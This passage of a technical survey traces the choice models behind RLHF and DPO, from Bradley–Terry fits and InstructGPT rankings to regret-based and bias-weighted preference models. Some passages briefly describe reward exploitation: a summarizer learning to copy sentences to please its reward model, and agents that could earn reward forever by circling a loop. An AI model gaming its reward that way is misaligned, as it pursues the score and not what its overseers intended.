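Neither of the 2011 papers cites neuroscience or the psychology of choice. The closest of the 17 works that Cheng and colleagues list is a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, which has "neuron-like elements" in its title but is about computer control. Akrour and colleagues' 29 references in 2011 are to machine learning, robotics and optimisation, and they mention Brochu and colleagues' paper only to explain why one of its search techniques wouldn't work for robots. By 2012, as described above, the same work had helped inspire how Akrour and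 colleagues chose demonstrations. In discussing earlier work, Wilson and colleagues likewise compare their method with imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and the two 2011 papers.

Christiano and colleagues cite 45 works, including Bradley and Terry's paper and works by the psychologists Luce and Shepard. They also cite Elo's book to explain that a difference in predicted reward works like a difference in chess ratings. None of the 45 is a study of the brain. The closest is a paper on training the controller of a prosthetic limb, which they cite as an example of learning from human feedback.

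Neuroscience does appear in two of the papers that Christiano and colleagues cite. One is Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which used the bee and birdsong models to motivate its question. Christiano and colleagues cite it for a method they couldn't use, because it needs someone to demonstrate the task. The other is DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on Atari games, which mentions dopamine neurons in its introduction. They use its network design and game settings. In both papers, the link is between neuroscience and reinforcement learning in general, not learning from comparisons.

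A missing citation doesn't rule out an influence, because authors cite only the influences they know about and choose to acknowledge. Chu and Ghahramani, for example, used Thurstone's formula without citing him.

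## 2019 to 2026: the choice model in language-model training

A person can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful, but nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so text was an obvious next use for reward models fitted to comparisons. In 2019 a group at OpenAI, including three people who had co-written the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, applied the method to language models.

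A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is the action.

### From the best of four to rankings of nine

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed people the start of a passage with four continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and asked them to pick the best. The researchers asked for picks because they had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Offering four continuations also let people compare more options for each opening they read. The reward model learned to predict the picks with the softmax rule, under which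 continuations with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would have chances of being picked of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, then trained the language model on the reward model's scores. The reward included a penalty for drifting from the original model:

R = r − λ ln(π / π₀)

π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers write λ as β, but it is not the inverse temperature of the raters' choices. With λ = 0.1, a text that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points. The penalty discourages the language model from producing kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, for which high scores are unreliable. People judged only the style of the continuations, so the penalty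 also served to keep them coherent.

After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Training worked less well for summarization. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Raters picked the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reward model may therefore have learned to favor copying rather than what the researchers considered a good summary.

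In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to pairs and worked more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. They released about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry equation, gave each whole summary a single score. People preferred summaries from a model trained on comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. After a correction for length, people still preferred summaries from the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

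In this study, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Two people who each independently prefer A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair is equally hard, an agreement rate of 73% therefore corresponds to a choice probability of about 84%, or a reward difference of 1.65.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds, producing InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36.

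When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so a prompt with nine answers counted no more than one with four.

Rankings also hide cyclic preferences. A rater who compares three answers in separate pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but can't express that in a ranking. Pairs taken from rankings therefore look more consistent than separate comparisons would, and they can't be used to test whether a person's choices fit a single scale.

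Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Their instructions during training were to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other goals, but for the final evaluation they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward model fitted to the evaluation judgements would have learned a different reward, even if the same people had made both sets of judgements.

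### Removing the separate reward model

The equation used in these studies is still current, although their language models are long out of date. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how a developer can fit the equation without training a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. The derivation of their method, usually called DPO, takes four steps.

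**1. Find the best policy for a given reward.** For one prompt, the developer wants the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier, c, as in the derivation of maximum entropy. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − λ ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − λ + c = 0

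Rearranging and taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀ exp(r/λ) over all possible answers. This is a softmax weighted by the original model's probabilities. It is of little direct use, because nobody can add up Z over every possible text.

**2. Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms of the same equation gives

r(y) = λ ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + λ ln Z

Suppose a language model can write only three poems, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that λ = 1. The original model writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. Z is then 2.79, and ln Z is 1.03.

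| Poem | Reward | Original probability | Best probability | λ ln(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 53% | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29% | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 18% | −1.03 |

Adding 1.03 to each number in the last column gives back the reward.

**3. Substitute into the Bradley–Terry model.** Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and λ ln Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels:

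P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ{ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]}))

For poems A and B, the difference is 0.97 + 0.03 = 1, which again gives 73%. The equation now contains only the probabilities of two language models.

**4. Fit the language model to the comparisons.** The loss for each pair is −ln P, as for a reward model, but training now adjusts the language model itself. At the start π equals π₀, so the model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, by an amount proportional to the predicted chance that the rejected answer would be preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

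DPO and PPO are designed to reach the same ideal policy, but PPO generates new answers during training and uses the reward model to score them, whereas standard DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 judged DPO's output better than the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. These experiments used models of at most six billion parameters, so they did not show which method works better at larger scales.

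DPO also has the problem that Zermelo found in tournaments without upsets. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero. The penalty for drifting can't prevent this, because in DPO it only sets the scale of the reward. In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic one to limit this effect.

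### Two meanings of "implicit reward"

Rafailov and colleagues call λ ln(π/π₀) the "implicit reward" of a language model. It measures how much more probable training has made a text, and is zero if training left the probability unchanged. Anyone with access to both language models, π and π₀, can calculate it exactly for any text. This makes it a different kind of quantity from a value inferred from a person's choices, which nobody can observe. Any two such models define an implicit reward, even if no person ever compared their output.

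The implicit reward estimates what people value only when a developer fits it to their comparisons, and only to the extent that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the form of the implicit reward doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, because for every reward function there is a language model whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

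That constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through an example with the bus engines that John Rust studied. The two "prompts" are an engine with low mileage and one with high mileage, and the two "answers" are to keep it or replace it. With λ = 0.5, the rewards come out as follows:

| Engine and decision | True reward | Implicit reward |
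|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The implicit reward preserves the differences within each mileage, 1.5 points for the first engine and 0.7 for the second. But it ranks keeping the low-mileage engine below keeping the other one, even though keeping the low-mileage engine has the higher true reward.

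### What the reward model learns about a rater

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Vincent Dumoulin and colleagues interpret the fitted reward in terms of the rater's preferences. They rescale the values in Luce's rule to add up to 1 and call the result, p, the rater's implicit preference distribution. Sanborn and Griffiths had sampled from the same kind of distribution.

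The average loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds, r(A) − r(B), equal the true log-odds, ln p(A) − ln p(B), for every pair of answers. The fitted reward therefore equals ln p plus a constant. The proof assumes that any pair of answers could appear in the data.

In their simulation, the options were numbers between −10 and 10, and the rater's distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider peak at 2.5 with 60%. The neural network recovered both peaks from comparisons of 32,768 random pairs.

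Even when the rater follows Luce's rule exactly, DPO doesn't train a language model to reproduce p. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the trained model's probabilities are instead proportional to π₀ × p^(1/λ), so they depend on both the original model and the rater. For the three poems, p is 67%, 24% and 9%, but with λ = 1 the trained model writes them 53%, 29% and 18% of the time. With λ = 0.5 the figures become 80%, 16% and 4%, so the model favours poem A more strongly than p does.

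Treating p as the probabilities of a language model also makes Luce's rule favor short texts, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as those of a simulated rater. Under Luce's rule, this rater preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, even though the model had learned to write only long ones. When the researchers divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, the figure fell to 5%. Real raters tend to prefer longer answers slightly, so the unadjusted rule would describe them badly.

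A more serious failure occurs when the data come from several people but the model treats them as one person's choices. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two raters comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. The data didn't record who made each choice, and a model trained on them learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

We can see why with three coffees: iced, lukewarm and hot. Suppose that one rater likes iced best and another likes hot best, that each makes half the choices, and that each almost always picks the coffee closer to their favourite. The raters disagree on every pair, so each pair splits 50-50. The best-fitting rewards are therefore equal, and a policy that follows them serves lukewarm coffee a third of the time. One person who enjoys both iced and hot coffee would produce different data. If that person's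 distribution were 45% iced, 10% lukewarm and 45% hot, lukewarm would lose to each of the others 82% of the time.

The same thing happened with language. When one simulated rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained model often wrote sentences of medium length. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, but they had to specify the number of groups in advance. The same approach failed on the sentences. Recording each rater's identity would be a simpler remedy. Because all these raters were simulated, the experiments show that a wrong assumption can have this effect, but not how often real raters disagree this way.

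### The rule in economics, statistics and decision theory

In 2026, researchers in other fields restated RLHF in their own terms, which clarified what each part of the method assumes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the reward model as a binary logit and traces a line from McFadden through Rust and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to DPO. It also interprets the drift penalty in Bayesian terms, with the original model as the prior distribution over answers and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. In the example with three poems, the prior is 20%, 30% and 50%, and the posterior is 53%, 29% and 18%.

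The economic view is most critical when the developer pools several people's choices. The survey describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They construct a case in which every rater prefers one answer to another, yet the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks them the other way round. This happens because the weights that best fit the other comparisons favour a feature that the preferred answer has slightly less of. The proof shows that fitting pooled comparisons can reverse a unanimous preference, but it doesn't establish that such reversals are common in practice, since a large neural network is far more flexible than a weighted sum.

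In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun explain that a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, or features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). A simple reward model is a weighted sum of these features. Fitting its weights to comparisons is then a logistic regression, a method familiar to statisticians, on the difference between the two answers' features. If a feature never differs between the two answers in any comparison, its weight cannot be estimated from the data.

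In the running example, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The answers differ in correctness, length and caution, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which of these the rater rewarded. The regression needs other pairs in which these features vary separately.

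A third restatement concerns the policy instead of the rater. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asks which principles would require an agent to choose by the softmax rule. Standard expected-utility theory gives no reason to choose at random, because a mixture of two actions can never be worth more than the better one. Pitis responds by separating chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes. The usual axioms apply to chance. For choice, with at least three actions available, Pitis adds the following conditions:

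- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- A better action is more probable, and improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

The first condition makes the ratio, ψ(d), an exponential function of the difference in value, d. The odds of a against c are the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). The second condition then fixes the value of having the choice, which is the average value of the actions plus the entropy of the policy divided by β.

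Suppose that actions A and B are worth 1 and 0, and β = 1. Having the choice is then worth 1.31, as it was for the agent that values randomness. Removing A leaves the agent with 0, a loss of 1.31, and removing B leaves it with 1, a loss of 0.31. Under Pitis's axioms, the probability of choosing an action is 1 − exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the one from removing that action. This gives 73% for A and 27% for B, the same as the softmax rule.

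Pitis calls the second condition a strong assumption that much of the proof relies on, and acknowledges that the independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when actions are similar. If an agent has one action worth 1 and gains an exact copy of it, the value of its choice rises from 1 to 1.69, although it can't do anything new. The axioms are also rules for designing an agent, so they provide no evidence that human raters choose by the softmax rule.

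They also do not directly justify the penalty used in RLHF, which measures drift from the original model instead of rewarding entropy. Under that penalty, the ratio between two answers' probabilities also depends on their original probabilities, which breaks the first condition. This helps when answers are similar. If the original model splits one answer's probability between two equally good wordings, their combined probability after training is the same as if there had been only one wording. The policy therefore avoids the red-bus/blue-bus problem, even though the raters' choice model still has it.

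### Comparisons beside checks, rubrics and AI judges

RLHF was central to ChatGPT's success, and in early 2023 it attracted much of the interest in post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. It is now one part of post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds in the edition of November 29, 2026. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. They then use RLHF and related methods, including DPO, to fit it to people's preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on an automatic check of, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

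According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and does less to improve the model's abilities. Automatic checks improve performance on tasks where a program can recognise success. The choice model is unnecessary for those tasks, because nobody has to infer the reward. It is still useful for questions such as which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

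Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons instead of people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a short list of written principles, and a reward model learns from those choices. In other methods, an AI judge scores each answer directly. A judge can also use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt.

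| Source of the reward | How an answer gets its score | Role of the choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A reward model predicts people's choices | Links the scores to people's choices |
| AI comparisons | A reward model predicts a language model's choices | Links the scores to the language model's choices |
| AI judge with a rubric | A language model grades the answer against written criteria | None, if the judge gives a score directly |
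| Automatic check | A program tests the answer | None |

An AI judge reduces labour costs, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, which reversed the apparent winner and came closer to the 58% among people. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements about as often as people agreed with each other (67% against 65%), so its answers were no noisier than a typical person's.

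*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the inferred reward changes meaning when a language model, instead of people, makes the comparisons. The equation stays the same, but the scores then describe that model's choices under the developer's instructions rather than the choices of a sample of people.

Comparisons also remain important for evaluation. Liu, Shi and Sun note that "arena" rankings, in which people compare the answers of competing models, have the same structure as the data used to train a reward model. It is harder to tell how much leading developers rely on each source of reward in training because much of the most advanced work, as Lambert writes, is hidden inside large technology companies.

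## 2020 to 2026: testing the choice rule on the people who compare

The experiments that made RLHF practical were weak evidence that people choose by the softmax rule, but researchers used the rule to interpret more and more kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating almost any human response to a robot as a softmax choice. To do this, the analyst has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for.

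When someone compares two clips, the options are those two clips, and each stands for itself. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the trajectories they could have demonstrated. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the arm's new position.

Switching a robot off is a choice too, because the person could have left it on. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to finish an errand worth 1 point, and it assigns a 50% probability to its owner minding. If the owner minds, crossing loses 3 points, so carrying on is worth 2 points less than stopping, and the softmax rule gives an 88% chance that the owner switches the robot off. If the owner doesn't mind, carrying on is worth 1 point more than stopping, and the chance is 27%. When the owner does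 switch it off, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they mind to 77%, so the robot has a reason to avoid the rug next time.

The analyst never observes these implicit options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead the analyst to infer the wrong reward. For example, if the owner was in another room, leaving the robot on is no evidence that they don't mind.

### Similar paths

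Demonstrations are especially vulnerable to the red bus/blue bus problem, because a robot can usually follow countless nearly identical paths. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's choices among paths show the effect that the softmax rule predicts.

In one experiment, 77 people saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Forty of them chose between two equally long paths, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 chose among the same left-hand path and three similar right-hand paths. If every right-hand path has the same reward, the softmax rule predicts that the left-hand share will fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%.

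Bobu and colleagues proposed dividing each path's usual weight by its total similarity to the available paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (sum of its similarities to all the paths)

The similarity of two paths is highest when their features are identical and falls towards zero as the features become more different. Near-copies therefore share the probability that a single path would have had. If the three right-hand paths count as copies, the corrected rule predicts that 47.5% of people will still go left. In the study, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the corrected one. With only 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the study is better evidence against the softmax prediction than for this correction. People also favoured one of the right-hand paths over the other two, which neither rule predicted.

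The same problem distorts what a robot infers from a demonstration. The softmax rule gives a demonstrated path with many close alternatives a low probability under any reward function, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few close alternatives. In simulations, the robot recovered the true reward better when it assumed the rule that the simulated people followed, whether that was the softmax rule or the corrected one.

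Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the researchers measured how consistent the inferred reward was when they compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative paths. In the laptop task, the corrected rule gave more consistent results than the softmax rule when the samples had 100 paths or fewer, and the two did equally well with larger samples. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the softmax rule was more consistent. They suspect that a few demonstrations with few close alternatives dominated the result every time, which would make the inferred reward consistent even if it was wrong.

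The correction makes no difference when a person compares only two clips, because similarity is the same in both directions. Pairwise comparisons therefore avoid this form of the problem, but they can still make a small difference in value look large when the two options are nearly identical, as with the poem and its copy with one spelling mistake corrected.

### Results or decisions?

When people compare two clips, the analyst still has to assume which property of the clips they judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge the sum of the rewards within each clip. Researchers call this sum the partial return, because a clip is only part of an episode. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues argued that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

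They measured this by regret. Let V be the total future reward that someone could collect from a given situation by acting as well as possible. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Regret is zero if every decision in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. Both rules are logistic, and they differ only in what they compare:

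Partial return: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σr₁ − Σr₂]))

Regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret₂ − regret₁]))

Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from the exit. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away from the exit.

| | Two steps towards the exit | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
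| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first rule predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret rule predicts that 98% of choices will go to the clip in which the robot approaches the exit.

When results depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck from regret by comparing the average value of the action taken at each step with that of the best action. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also some regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

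The regret rule also fixes a weakness of the 2017 method, whose comparisons couldn't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Adding 2 points to every step in the maze would make it best to stay away from the exit. Approaching the exit would then be a mistake under the regret rule, so people who prefer a clip that does so give evidence against the altered reward. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made by the regret rule always determine which behaviour is best, and that choices made by partial return sometimes don't.

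In an experiment to find out which rule people follow, online participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars for the destination, the road surfaces and various obstacles. The final data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had passed a test of their understanding. The average penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability a rule assigned to a person's answer, was 0.62 for the partial-return rule and 0.57 for the regret rule, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57%. The regret rule fitted better, but neither rule predicted individual answers well.

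Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. This is more direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the goal as maximising the van's overall earnings.

### Fitting the wrong rule

Most developers still use the partial-return equation. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what a model fitted with this equation learns if people actually choose by regret.

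In that case, the best-fitting numbers for the steps are their regrets with the sign reversed, which researchers call the optimal advantage. In the maze, a step towards the exit gets 0. A step away gets −2, because it wastes one step and makes another necessary. A developer who expected to recover the true reward, −1 for every step, would have learned the optimal advantage instead.

An agent trained on these numbers can still learn the best behaviour. The highest possible total is zero, and the agent reaches it only by making the best decision at every step. Learning may even be easier, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was a mistake. This could help explain why some agents in the 2017 experiments did better with a learned reward than with the true one.

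However, errors in the fitted numbers can make the steps around a loop add up to more than zero, and the agent can then earn reward forever by going in circles. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend taking the action with the highest number in each situation, instead of treating the numbers as a reward and running reinforcement learning.

The numbers may also fail if the environment changes. If someone blocks the direct route to the exit, a robot that gets 0 for every attempted step towards the exit can push against the barrier forever without penalty. Under the true reward, the robot would lose a point for each attempt, so it would do better to take a detour.

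The two rules usually coincide in language-model training, where developers treat a complete answer as a single step. They could differ over a conversation or a long task. For instance, a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later.

### What people think will happen next

The regret rule uses the true value of each situation, so it assumes that people know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a score that allows them to be wrong:

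score = sum of rewards in the clip + the future reward the person expects after it

They call this the bootstrapped return. We can adapt their example to a corridor of seven squares, with a treasure worth 10 points in the rightmost square. A robot starts in the second square from the left and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A it moves one step left, and in clip B it moves two steps right. The person comparing the clips may think that the left end is a dead end, or that a robot leaving the corridor on the left reappears on the right.

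| Belief about the left end | Score of clip A | Score of clip B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B, 88% |
| Leads round to the right | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A, 95% |

The partial-return rule predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time whatever they believe, because A has one step fewer.

Suppose the left end is a dead end, but the person believes it isn't and chooses A. An analyst who applies the regret rule with a correct map will conclude that the person wants the robot to be at the left end. Marklund and Van Roy instead estimate the rewards and the person's expectations as two separate functions, so the false belief affects only the estimated expectations. Comparing clips that end in the same square helps to separate the two functions, because the person expects the same future after both clips and only the rewards can explain the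 choice.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers a suitable reward function when people judge each clip by the future they imagine after it, provided that their preferences about complete futures follow some reward function. It also works for people who judge clips by partial return alone. The evidence is proofs and simulated choices, so it doesn't establish that real raters form expectations this way.

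### Changing the people to fit the rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm assumes, instead of looking for a rule that describes people better. They used the same kind of delivery task and again taught everyone the rewards beforehand.

Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen while they compared clips. Others first learned to calculate one of these quantities, and some of this group then compared clips from a new task with different rewards. For the remaining participants, only the question changed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which reflected "better decision-making".

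| Change | Intended rule | People (changed/control) | Choices closer to the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
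| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the scores worked for both rules, but developers can do this only if they already know the reward function. Training is more practical, though people who learned to calculate regret did not carry the skill over to a new task and reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned to calculate partial return. Changing the question is the easiest option, but it had a small effect. In another experiment, where some moves had random results, a question meant to make people consider the whole expected outcome instead moved their choices significantly towards the regret rule.

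The groups that received training or a new question had nine or ten people each. The statistical tests for these groups compared individual answers, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. However, in the new task, untrained people's choices fitted the regret rule better than trained people's choices fitted the partial-return rule, which supports the regret rule independently of the training.

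One objection is that these methods alter what the researcher is trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. They could argue this because everyone in the study had learned the same rewards. A developer who asks people to compare chatbot answers doesn't know their rewards, so can't tell whether a new question has changed how they express their values or led them to answer by a different standard. For example, a person asked which path has better immediate outcomes can answer correctly while preferring the other path.

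But a neutral question doesn't avoid this problem, because each person still has to decide what "prefer" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train an AI system. They suggest treating comparisons as answers to a survey, which depend on the wording as well as the person's opinion.

Choices that match the rule more closely don't guarantee a better learned reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use partial return, people's choices moved closer to that rule, but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguities that remain even when people follow the rule perfectly.

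### When errors aren't random

The inverse temperature β lets an analyst allow for careless answers, but a bias pushes many answers in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

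If three quarters of raters choose the wrong answer, the softmax rule gives that answer a higher reward. No positive value of β can prevent this, because changing β for the whole dataset only rescales the rewards.

Horter and colleagues therefore give every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[θ − D]))

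β falls to one half when D equals the constant θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.047. When the two answers' scores are equal, a comparison's influence on training is proportional to its β. Three choices that the judge rates as biased then count for about 0.14 in total, against 0.95 for one that it rates as sound, so the minority choice can outweigh the majority.

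The judge assesses the chosen answer rather than the question. A correct answer to the Linda puzzle is especially informative, and a method that treated every answer to a tricky question as unreliable would discard it.

To test the method, Horter and colleagues used questions with known answers and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, a language model trained with a fixed β gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. With a separate β for each comparison, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases on which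 the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point.

The researchers could define these simulated raters' errors in advance. But two poems about a goldfish have no correct ranking, so a judge that discounts a reader's choice may simply have different taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and defend their method by saying they apply it only to biases psychologists have documented over many years.

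### One score for many raters

Some methods use a separate β for each rater instead of each comparison. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models that estimate the options' scores and the raters' consistency together. Raters whose choices fit the shared scores then have more influence. This is sensible if all the raters are trying to judge the same quality and some are careless. But the choices of a careful rater with unusual taste will also fit the shared scores badly, so the model may treat that rater as careless.

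*Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes the opposite view for subjective tasks, citing evidence that some disagreement recurs reliably and reflects real differences in interpretation. It proposes training AI judges to predict the whole distribution of people's judgements instead of a single correct answer. People also differ in how they rate answers from 0 to 100, with some using the whole scale and others only part of it. According to *PEBS* (2026), a reward model fitted to their pooled ratings describes an average rater who matches none of the real ones.

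In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Leaving out the rater's identity led to lukewarm coffee in the simulations by Dumoulin and colleagues, and can also hide a strong objection.

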